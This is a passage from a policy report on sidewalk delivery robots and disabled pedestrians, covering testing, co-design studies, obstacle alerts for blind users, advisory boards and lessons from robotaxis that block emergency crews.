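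Simulation is most useful for comparing software versions. An operator can run the old and new software through the same 100,000 encounters overnight and look for people for whom the new version works worse. Simulations can also include situations too dangerous for a volunteer, such as a car approaching someone stuck at a blocked ramp. The failure rate in a simulator is a poor estimate of the rate on the street because both the sensors and the people are simulated. Testers should check the simulator by recreating the track tests in it. If a robot clears the ramp in two seconds in the simulator but takes seven on the track, the simulator needs to be corrected before anyone relies on its other results.

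Only monitored service on real streets can measure how often a robot gets in people's way. Unlike the other two methods, it exposes the public to those failures, so the robots should pass the track test first and begin on wide sidewalks.

A city could base permit conditions on the results, as South Korea did for Hyundai's robot at crosswalks. A robot that failed the head-on test could operate only on wide sidewalks, and one that could not clear a ramp without a remote connection would need an attendant at crossings. Before deploying a major software update, the operator would repeat the seven track tests. This would take three days, a modest delay for a change that affects hundreds of robots.

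## What disabled people gain from the robots and what say they have

A robot that passed all seven track tests would still take up space on the sidewalk. Operators say that disabled people benefit in return, chiefly from food and grocery deliveries to those who find it hard to go out. How much that makes up for blocked sidewalks depends partly on whether the robots help the same people they block.

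### What people with mobility disabilities asked for

The most direct evidence comes from the co-design study by Han and colleagues, who interviewed disabled people and roboticists separately and then had people from both groups design robots together. The 15 disabled interviewees were 32.5 years old on average, and 12 of them used wheelchairs. In video calls of 60 to 80 minutes, the interviewees discussed how robots of different sizes and speeds would affect them on narrow, sloping or crowded sidewalks and in bad weather.

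The researchers did not ask participants to rank the problems, but all 15 worried about access to curb ramps and the shortage of sidewalk space. Fourteen reacted badly to a picture of several robots on one sidewalk. Ten described how they would get past a robot that didn't make way, and few of their options were good. Several would back up or leave the sidewalk, though one said his wheelchair could sink into wet grass.

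Even so, 12 of the 15 were interested in using delivery robots. All 15 were worried about space, so those 12 wanted the service but also feared the robots would get in their way. This overlap is a reason not to sort disabled people into supporters and opponents. Their interest is weak evidence of demand, though, because people often express interest in a service they have only seen on video. The group was also small and fairly young, and the study did not cover blind people.

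The interviewees thought delivery alone would do too little for disabled people, and some liked the idea of robots that clear snow or report potholes. They also wanted to be able to tell a robot to move, by voice or with a button. Serve Robotics (2026) says the company has since demonstrated Maggie, a robot that holds conversations, at a technology conference, but that doesn't show that such a robot would move off a ramp when asked on the street. One interviewee feared that voice recognition would fail with some accents, and it could also fail for people whose disability affects their speech.

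Each of the four design workshops paired one disabled person with one roboticist for 90 minutes. The pairs came up with:

- a rentable robot that follows its user and carries heavy bags
- a shopping cart with an arm that fetches groceries from shelves
- a guide that escorts wheelchair users across the street and warns drivers
- a sidewalk snow plow

The woman who helped design the shopping cart, whom the researchers call Adrianne, uses a power wheelchair and has limited use of her hands. With a person helping, she could collect five items in about 20 minutes. Her partner, who runs a robotics company, admitted that a robot would be slower. She said she would accept it taking three times as long because she disliked inconveniencing people and wanted to shop by herself, a benefit that measuring the robot's speed would not capture.

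None of the four designs delivers takeout, which suggests that restaurant delivery is not the first job the participants would give a sidewalk robot. The researchers had told the pairs to put accessibility first, though, so this doesn't mean that the participants would reject delivery robots.

### Delivery that stops at the curb

In *The Americans With Disabilities Act (ADA) Is For Everyone*, a post from the summer of 2026, Michele Lee argues that poor transportation makes it harder for disabled people to buy groceries or collect prescriptions, which makes reliable delivery closer to a necessity than a convenience. Lee has used a wheelchair since a car crash in 2003 and knows the problem firsthand, but is also senior manager of public policy and accessibility at Serve, which sells deliveries.

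This is a good argument for delivery but a weaker one for robots, because human couriers already deliver. A courier can climb steps and put the bag on a table inside the door. A robot usually waits outside while the customer comes out, opens the lid and lifts out the order. A cane user in the first workshop, whom the researchers call Lily, said bending down to a robot could throw her off balance. Adrianne might be unable to lift the bag. A robot that stops at the curb would be least useful to the people who most need delivery, such as those who are ill in bed or live up a flight of stairs.

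Poor sidewalks limit the benefit further. A wheelchair user who cannot leave home because a curb ramp is missing has a strong reason to order delivery, but the missing ramp may also prevent a wheeled robot from reaching them.

Robots could still help where couriers are scarce. Coco's robots in Washington, D.C., take food orders that drivers don't want, according to WTOP News' *Your next DC food delivery could arrive via a WALL-E like robot* (2026). If drivers turn down short trips because the pay is low, a robot might bring a disabled customer who lives near the restaurant a meal that would otherwise come late or not at all. If the company passed on its savings, robot delivery might also be cheaper, which would matter to people on low incomes.

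A delivery app could avoid most of the problems at the curb by giving every customer, at no extra charge, the option that Chicago customers have to opt out of robot delivery. That option would be less useful if robots replaced so many couriers that choosing a person meant a much longer wait.

### Obstacle alerts for blind pedestrians

Some blind people would benefit from the robots without ordering anything. In April 2026, Coco announced that it would send data about sidewalk obstacles to BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people. Gioino explains that when a robot encounters something blocking the sidewalk, it adds the obstacle to Coco's map, and the app gives users a spoken warning about 10 meters (33 feet) before they reach it. The warnings come in 26 languages and cover all six cities where Coco was then operating.

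The map keeps each obstacle for a set time. A fallen scooter might stay on it for six hours and construction for a week. The next robot to pass checks whether the obstacle is still there. BlindSquare users can report that an obstacle is gone, which also corrects the map the robots use.

An accurate warning would give a blind person walking at 3 miles per hour about seven seconds to react, much more than the step or two of notice a cane gives. But users would still need a cane or guide dog, because the warnings could be wrong. A phone's location can easily be off by 5 meters, and more among tall buildings, so the user may not know which side of the sidewalk is blocked. The map also goes out of date between robot visits. If a robot passes every two hours, a new obstacle will lie there for an hour on average before one detects it. And if someone moves a scooter ten minutes after a robot records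 it, the map could cause false warnings until the next robot arrives.

BlindSquare has about 90,000 downloads across 190 countries, so probably few people regularly use it in Coco's six cities. It is unclear how many of them have received a warning, or whether it helped. Gioino's examples of hazards include scooters and construction, but not the robots. Coco knows where its robots are, so it could add them to the alerts to warn blind users about a robot waiting at the next corner.

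### Finding the broken ramps

Robots can also find places where a city should build or repair a ramp. Coco analyzed its map of Abbot Kinney, the part of Venice with the 14-inch curbs, and identified three places where new ramps would connect the whole neighborhood. Coco's chief executive, Zach Rash, told Gioino that Los Angeles then built them. If he is right, this is the clearest benefit to wheelchair users so far. They can use the ramps without an app or a delivery account, and the ramps will remain if Coco leaves. The ramps also let Coco's robots reach more customers, so Coco had its own reason to ask for them.

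*Accessibility and The Crowded Sidewalk* (Bennett, Ackerman and colleagues, 2021) raises an objection to sharing data about curb ramps. Volunteers map the ramps so that disabled people can plan routes and press cities for repairs, but a robot company can use the same maps to decide where to send its fleet. Sharing the data could therefore bring more robots to the ramps that disabled people depend on. This is a reason to attach conditions to the data, such as a rule that robots may not wait on any mapped ramp. Keeping the maps private would do more harm than good, since operators can make their own and disabled people mostly can't.

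A city doesn't need a delivery fleet to survey its sidewalks. Pleasanton, California, has used Daxbot robots to look for places where it could improve conditions for pedestrians. In September, Trujano (2026) reported in *Robot traverses sidewalks, streets in Pleasanton to assess accessibility, safety* that one of them crossed Main Street against a red light. This could endanger a blind person who hears the robot set off and takes the sound to mean it is safe to cross.

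The Pleasanton survey also led to a privacy dispute. By October, a growing number of residents wanted limits on the data the robots collect, after one of them found there were practically none (Trujano, 2026, *Group of Pleasanton residents seek stronger data privacy restrictions*). But a survey robot leaves once it has covered the streets, while a delivery fleet is there every day. A city that mainly wants a list of broken ramps can get one from a survey robot with far less disruption, so the list is a poor reason to admit a delivery fleet. Whichever robot produces the list, nobody benefits from it until the city pays for the repairs.

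### How disabled people have tried to change the rules

Bennett and colleagues studied how much say disabled people had when scooters, shared bikes and robots arrived. Two of the six researchers are disabled, including Emily Ackerman, whom a robot blocked in Pittsburgh. They interviewed 24 people, including disabled residents, activists, city staff, company employees and workers who charged the scooters. Most of the interviews were about bikes and scooters. The researchers chose people for their experience with the subject, so the study is better evidence of how decisions happened than of how common each view is.

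The activists' clearest success was in Seattle. In 2017, the city let three companies each put out up to 4,000 rental bikes that riders could leave almost anywhere. When blind residents held a fitness walk, one man went ahead to throw bikes onto the grass before the others reached them. The residents spoke at city council meetings, and city staff promised to work with them but didn't respond afterward. After local television covered the problem, the city invited them to a meeting. The meeting's organizers wanted questions handwritten on cards, but the blind activists insisted on asking theirs aloud.

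The activists had more influence after that. The companies paid for videos, led by disabled people, that taught riders where to park. In 2019, the city checked bike parking every quarter, penalized companies for badly parked bikes, and used permit fees to build parking areas. Seattle could do this because companies needed its permission to operate. The activists also needed persistence and press coverage, and they got the changes only after months of finding bikes in their way.

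Ackerman's complaint in Pittsburgh had a quicker but smaller effect. Starship's robots returned after four days, with changes to their maps. A year later, state representative Sara Innamorato raised Ackerman's experience at a hearing on Pennsylvania's robot bill and was told that the state hoped cities would ask companies for plans to keep accessible routes clear. The law that followed left cities little power to require such plans.

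Speaking out can also bring abuse and threats. Ackerman told the researchers that the abuse she received online made her feel unsafe on her own campus. Mark Chaney's video of his collision with a Serve robot drew more than 26 million views in under two weeks, and Disability Scoop reports that he received death threats. Other disabled people who saw this may well have decided not to report a robot.

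### Serve's accessibility council

Chaney asked Serve to set up an accessibility council, not for a ban, and said that disabled people should at least be in the room when companies design these systems. Serve said it was "fast-tracking" a council, according to the entertainment site Suggest. It is unclear whether the council has ever met. Lee's post, published about a year after the collision, describes other ways Serve works with disabled people but does not mention a council.

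Lee's job gives at least one wheelchair user some influence inside Serve. Lee previously led accessibility strategy at the self-driving car company Cruise, according to CES's conference biography, *Michele Lee*. At Serve, Lee helps develop and test sounds and lights for the robots, and uses the data the robots collect to press for sidewalk repairs. But the post does not identify any change to how the robots yield. An outside council could criticize the company more freely than an employee can, especially if it published its advice and Serve had to respond.

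Serve also sponsored the 2026 conference of the National Council on Independent Living, which supports centers that help disabled people live independently. Sponsorship could make an organization more reluctant to criticize the robots, though it doesn't mean that the organization endorses them. A city that wants disabled people's views should therefore also hear from groups that take no money from operators.

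Han and colleagues interviewed roboticists, who explained why companies tend to neglect accessibility. One engineer's employer ranked new features by how many people they would affect and how little work they took, which puts a feature for wheelchair users near the bottom. The same engineer said that showing disabled people's responses had helped in pitches to public bodies. Companies therefore have a reason to consult disabled people even if they don't intend to change much. Han and colleagues warn that companies could use accessibility features to justify putting more robots on sidewalks. A city can guard against this by asking what an operator changed after each consultation.

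### West Hollywood's advisory board

Disabled residents of West Hollywood have objected to the robots from the start. When the council approved the first test, resident Yola Dore said that people with limited mobility would have to compete with robots on crowded sidewalks, according to WEHOonline's *City Council Approves Test of Sidewalk Delivery Robots*. The city's Disabilities Advisory Board reviewed the program in March 2025 and sent its chair to speak at a council meeting in May.

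The board met again 12 days after Chaney's collision in the city that September. According to the City of West Hollywood's minutes, the vice chair described the incident and the chair repeated earlier concerns about enforcement. City staff encouraged members to raise the planned expansion during public comment periods at the council and two commissions. Any resident can speak during those periods, so the advisory board had little more formal power on this question than the public.

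The penalties and fees in the city's 2026 contracts address some of the concerns the board raised in March, including a complaint that the city earned nothing from the robots. The board probably influenced these terms, but city planners had their own reasons for wanting penalties. Some board members also wanted a pause but did not get one.

Toronto's accessibility committee had much more effect, since its proposal led to the city's ban. In Los Angeles, the council motion to review the robot program came a week after Chaney's collision (City of Los Angeles, 2025), but the timing alone doesn't show that the collision prompted the motion. An advisory board would have more reliable influence if the council had to reply to its recommendations in writing before renewing a permit.

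### What would show a net benefit

Totals can mislead in the same way as average delays. Suppose 200 wheelchair users live in a neighborhood with robots. Twenty of them order by robot and save an hour a week each, while the other 180 each lose five minutes a week to blocked sidewalks. The group saves 1,200 minutes a week and loses 900, which is a net gain, although nine in ten of its members are worse off.

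Compensation can also miss the people who bear the burden, as Seattle's experience with bikes shows. The city spent some of its permit fees on free rentals of adaptive bikes, which people with various disabilities can ride, and rentals rose by at least 250 percent. Disabled people told Bennett and colleagues that they valued this, but the bikes were for recreation in a few places and did not help anyone get to work. Riders had to pay for rentals again after the city's partnership with the rental center ended.

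A city could measure how much robot delivery benefits disabled people by recruiting disabled volunteers and randomly assigning each order to a robot or a courier. It would record the price, the wait, and whether the customer got the food without help. If robots did no better than couriers, operators could not count delivery itself as a benefit of the robots for disabled customers, even if those customers were satisfied.

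To measure the burden, the city would survey disabled residents before the robots arrived and again a year later, in neighborhoods that got them and in similar ones that did not. It would ask how often people went out, how often something blocked them, and whether they had given up any routes. The city would need to analyze the answers separately for blind people, wheelchair users and others. A random sample of 400 people gives percentages accurate to within about 5 points, but percentages for a subgroup of 100 are accurate only to within about 10. A city with few disabled residents might therefore have to pool its results with those of neighboring cities.

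The case that the robots bring a net benefit would be strong if most people in each group were better off and hardly anyone had lost a route they relied on. Operators could make this more likely by keeping robots off ramps and offering to bring orders to the door, and they could do both without waiting for the survey.

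## What carries over to other robots in public places

A robotaxi that stops in front of a fire engine causes much the same problem as a delivery robot that stops on a curb ramp. The robotaxi may hit no one, and its software may be working as its engineers intended, but other people bear the consequences. Some lessons from delivery robots therefore apply to driverless cars, and perhaps to security robots and humanoids. But cars are much heavier and faster than delivery robots, and they are subject to a detailed road code and a federal regulator.

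### Driverless cars that stop in the way

In July 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) told developers of driverless cars that it had found a clear pattern of their vehicles interfering with first responders. According to HSToday's *DOT Warns Autonomous Vehicles Must Safely Interact With First Responders*, cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. NHTSA pointed out that human drivers who obstruct first responders can face fines and even jail. In its letter, the agency threatened enforcement but, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes, named no company and set no performance standard.

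A single cause can stop a whole fleet. In December 2025, a power outage stalled Waymo robotaxis across San Francisco, according to KALW's *New federal bill would create safety regulations for driverless cars* (2026). Fire crews are also likely to be busy during an outage. After that incident and another traffic jam in July, Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state for new standards, including proof that the cars can handle large crowds, KQED reports.

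Regulators have not always treated a long stop as a safety problem. Autonomy Global's *Driving Autonomy, Defending Stability*, a trade-press account of remarks by NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, lists stopping in a lane for a long time among "odd but annoying behaviors," separate from the unsafe actions that trigger enforcement. Whether a stop seems annoying or dangerous may depend on who it blocks. A fire department has dispatch records and can call the mayor, but a wheelchair user who can't reach a curb ramp because a robotaxi has stopped there usually has no such records or access to officials.

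*Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (Conklin, 2026) reports that California law did not require robotaxi companies to send help when their cars crashed or blocked a road, so local emergency crews could be left to deal with them. A state bill to set standards for remote operators and on-scene technicians was awaiting an Assembly vote in August. Kirkland already requires more of delivery robot companies through its 30-minute retrieval rule for robots that break down.

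### What federal crash reports leave out

Driverless cars that hit people leave a much better public record than delivery robots do. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 16, 2025, covers crashes in which a car's automated system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. The company has five days to report such a crash if someone died or went to the hospital, a vehicle struck a "vulnerable road user" (which includes people in wheelchairs), an airbag deployed, or a vehicle was towed away. Companies have until the middle of the next month to report less serious crashes, such as those with more than $1,000 of property damage. A company that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

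However, the order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A robotaxi could block an ambulance for ten minutes without triggering a report. NHTSA can still investigate incidents that don't involve a crash, but it has to learn of them some other way.

The definition also counts a car as involved in a crash if it contributed to another vehicle hitting someone, for example by the way it braked. A similar provision would improve the rules for delivery robots. It would probably require a robot's operator to report a crash in which a car hit someone the robot had kept in the road.

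The federal reporting rules may change. The *AV Safety Data Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2025, is meant to improve incident reporting. NHTSA has proposed extending and modifying its requirements, and Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supports keeping reporting mandatory. Either the bill or NHTSA's proposal could be used to add obstructions to the incidents that must be reported.

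### Where the comparison with cars fails

A car is much heavier and faster than a delivery robot, so a wrong move is much more dangerous. A robot that creeps off a ramp when its software is uncertain will probably cause a bump at worst, but a car that creeps forward when its software can't interpret a smoky scene could run over a firefighter. A fail-safe stop is therefore more often the right choice for a car, although a long stop can also do more harm if it delays an ambulance.

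A robotaxi's failures are easier to define than a sidewalk robot's because cars are subject to the road code. Drivers must pull over for sirens and obey traffic signals, whereas people on sidewalks mostly rely on habit. A regulator can often name the rule a robotaxi broke, but may have to write new rules for sidewalk robots before it can identify a violation.

Federal oversight is the other large difference. NHTSA can investigate defects in cars and push for recalls, and HSToday reports that the agency has begun developing national performance standards for automated vehicles. Delivery robots seem to have no such regulator, so cities have more reason to set their own rules. Roads are also more uniform than sidewalks, where the clear width can change within a block.

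### San Diego and Minneapolis seek local control

San Diego's transit board asked California in January 2026 to restore local control and let communities vote on whether to allow driverless vehicles, according to Times of San Diego (2026). It also planned to file formal protests about Waymo with two state agencies. Two months later, the San Diego Accessibility Advisory Board's *Ensuring Equitable and Accessible Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles in San Diego* (2026) urged the city to regulate the service so that it would not make transportation less fair for disabled and older people.

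San Diego's city council unanimously passed a resolution in September asking the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars operate (Voice of San Diego, *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo*, 2026). The proposed text also supported protections for workers and a federal bill on emergency response (KOGO News, *SD Rollout Of Autonomous Cars To Slow Down?*, 2026). The resolution was only a request, and local transportation officials were still calling for more control in November, after a ban on Waymo's cars on California freeways and an incident at a San Diego trolley station (Murga, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*, 2026).

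The Minneapolis City Council passed an ordinance requiring a human safety monitor in every autonomous rideshare vehicle, but Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it. An attempt to override the veto failed 7–5 on October 15, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*. The override needed nine votes. Supporters wanted to protect thousands of rideshare jobs, while Frey called the rules a back-door ban, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). Waymo was still testing in the city with people behind the wheel and had no customers there yet.

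A monitor could quickly drive a stalled car out of an ambulance's way, just as San Francisco's attendants could drag a delivery robot off a ramp. But a permanent monitor removes most of the savings from not having a driver, so Frey's objection has some merit. The council could have required monitors only for a company's first few months, as an early Pennsylvania bill did for delivery robots. Neighboring St. Paul chose to study safety, data-sharing and worker protections first.

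Both disputes are partly about jobs, so they are weak evidence that local control reduces obstruction. A complaint from Austin addresses the lack of local control more directly. A 2017 Texas law prevents cities from regulating driverless cars, and fire captain Matt McElearney said that "enforcement is very limited on our end," according to Daily Dispatch's *First responders working to make autonomous vehicles safer in one Texas city*.

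### Security robots and humanoids

A security robot can work as its owner intends and still make a sidewalk less public. In 2017, San Francisco's SPCA, an animal charity, used one in a way that drove homeless people away. After public protests, the city's public works department ordered the charity to keep the robot off public sidewalks or face a $1,000 daily fine, according to *Robots, Regulation, and the Changing Nature of Public Space* (Thomasen, 2020). The protesters objected to the robot's purpose, so a better yielding system would not have satisfied them.

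Rules for delivery robots may not cover other robots in public places. Washington State's law applies to devices that mainly carry property, so it would exclude a patrol robot, though it might include a humanoid under 120 pounds carrying groceries. Toronto's ban is broader because it covers automated devices that do a task as well as those that carry goods.

In *Make Room for Robots*, Moe and Andrews (2026) suggest starting with the kind of space a robot occupies, the interactions it creates and the infrastructure it needs. They distinguish private spaces, semipublic spaces, public rights-of-way and airspace, which already have their own rules. A city following this approach could forbid any robot, wheeled or legged, to stand on a curb ramp that someone needs, but it would still need different safety tests for different machines.

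Atlanta's council acted in October 2026 to prohibit armed robots, according to Ritchie (2026) in *Atlanta City Council halts 'robots with guns,' endorses Starbucks boycott*. The measure does not address how robots share space with pedestrians.

It is unclear whether any government has adopted rules specifically for humanoids on sidewalks. South Korea's certificate for outdoor mobile robots may be the closest model because it includes a test of dynamic stability. The robot bills before the country's parliament could add to the certificate.

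Legs could make yielding easier, because a humanoid could step onto the grass or over a curb. But many two-legged robots need power to stay upright, and one as heavy as an adult would fall with far more energy than a light delivery robot has at walking pace. Cutting the power may therefore be a poor way to make a humanoid safe, especially near someone who cannot move away quickly.

### Four rules to consider

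Companies should have to report obstructions as well as collisions. The evidence for this rule is strongest for delivery robots, because Chicago's official injury reports missed the kind of incident residents complained about most. NHTSA's findings about first responders suggest it would also help with robotaxis, but extending it to humanoids is extrapolation.

The best objection is that stops are too common to report. A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, with each making 20 trips a day, would stop 40,000 times a day just to pick up and drop off passengers. A city could limit reports to stops that hold up an emergency crew, block someone at a curb ramp, or require a worker to come and move the vehicle. It could collect the rest as monthly totals.

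Good laboratory evidence supports testing robots with the people least like an average pedestrian. That evidence includes the Montreal detectors' trouble with canes and Jutta Treviranus's tests of self-driving models, so the concern clearly applies to cars. But there is still no good evidence that such tests reduce failures on the street, and the idea that they would help with security robots and humanoids is an extrapolation.

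Tests with volunteers may be hard to turn into federal standards. The Vehicle Safety Act requires standards to be objective, and a volunteer never moves exactly the same way twice, so a company that failed could dispute the result. NHTSA could base the pass-or-fail test on dummies that follow recorded human movements. Volunteers would still help find failures that the dummies miss.

The case for making someone liable when a robot blocks the way is mostly extrapolation, even for delivery robots. The evidence shows that the person who is stuck usually bears the loss, but it doesn't show whether charging a company for each blockage would change its behavior. For robotaxis, such a charge would at least resemble the penalties human drivers already face for impeding emergency crews.

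A charge could also encourage a company to keep its vehicles moving when the software is unsure. That might be an acceptable risk with a light robot on a ramp, but it could be deadly with a car. It would be safer to charge for failing to clear the way promptly after a request. The federal bill San Diego supported would help because it would create a 24-hour hotline between public officials and companies, as the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin announced in *Rep. Mullin Introduces Bill to Standardize Autonomous Vehicles Protocol During Emergencies* (2026). A city could measure the response time from an official's call.

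Experience with sidewalks gives some support for letting local governments keep the power to revoke permission to operate. Seattle got better bike parking partly because companies needed its permission to operate, whereas Coral Gables had little leverage over delivery robots it could not ban. But no city is known to have revoked a permit for blocking pedestrians, so the effect of using the power is unknown.

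The strongest objection to local control of robotaxis is that one trip can cross several cities, and a company cannot build a different car for each. A local council could also shut down a safe service to protect jobs. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill before Congress, would require federal safety standards by September 2027, Fox News reports. It would make more sense for federal regulators to control the car's design and for cities to control where and when it may operate. Mullin's bill is a small step in this direction because it lets officials ask companies to keep cars out of an area during an emergency. The case for full local control is stronger for security robots and humanoids on sidewalks, because they use the same uneven and crowded space as delivery robots.

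### When rules for robots restrict people

Those four rules would restrict companies, but Kristen Thomasen, a Canadian law professor, argues that laws about robots can also weaken people's claim to public space. A law that protects robots from damage or sets aside room for them might limit what people can do there, and even a safety rule can have this effect.

Thomasen's main example is a drone ban at the Standing Rock pipeline protests in 2016. After Aaron Turgeon, an Indigenous journalist, used a drone to film police violence, federal aviation officials banned the public from flying drones there. Police could still fly theirs, and only one journalist received an exemption. The ban was officially about safety, but it left police with an aerial view of the protest that protesters could no longer get.

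A law against obstructing delivery robots could cause a similar problem on a sidewalk. If it were broadly written, Sarah Ahern, a witness to the Jersey City bicycle crash, could have broken it by stopping the robot afterward.

Thomasen traces such choices to different ideas of what public space is for. A Canadian court upheld Vancouver's limits on panhandling partly because it saw the sidewalk's main purpose as orderly movement. On that view, an efficient delivery robot may have a better claim to the sidewalk than someone who is resting or protesting. Basing the rules on what the majority finds pleasant is also risky, since people could ban a robot that helps a disabled person take part in public life just because they dislike it.

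Thomasen proposes that lawmakers never put a robot's entry ahead of people's access, and that when a robot makes a place easier to use, they avoid giving access to only some people. The first principle would rule out requiring a wheelchair user to back up for a delivery robot. That principle is harder to apply to small delays, since almost any robot will sometimes make someone wait a second or two. A city could reasonably accept those delays but refuse any robot service that makes people give up a route they rely on.
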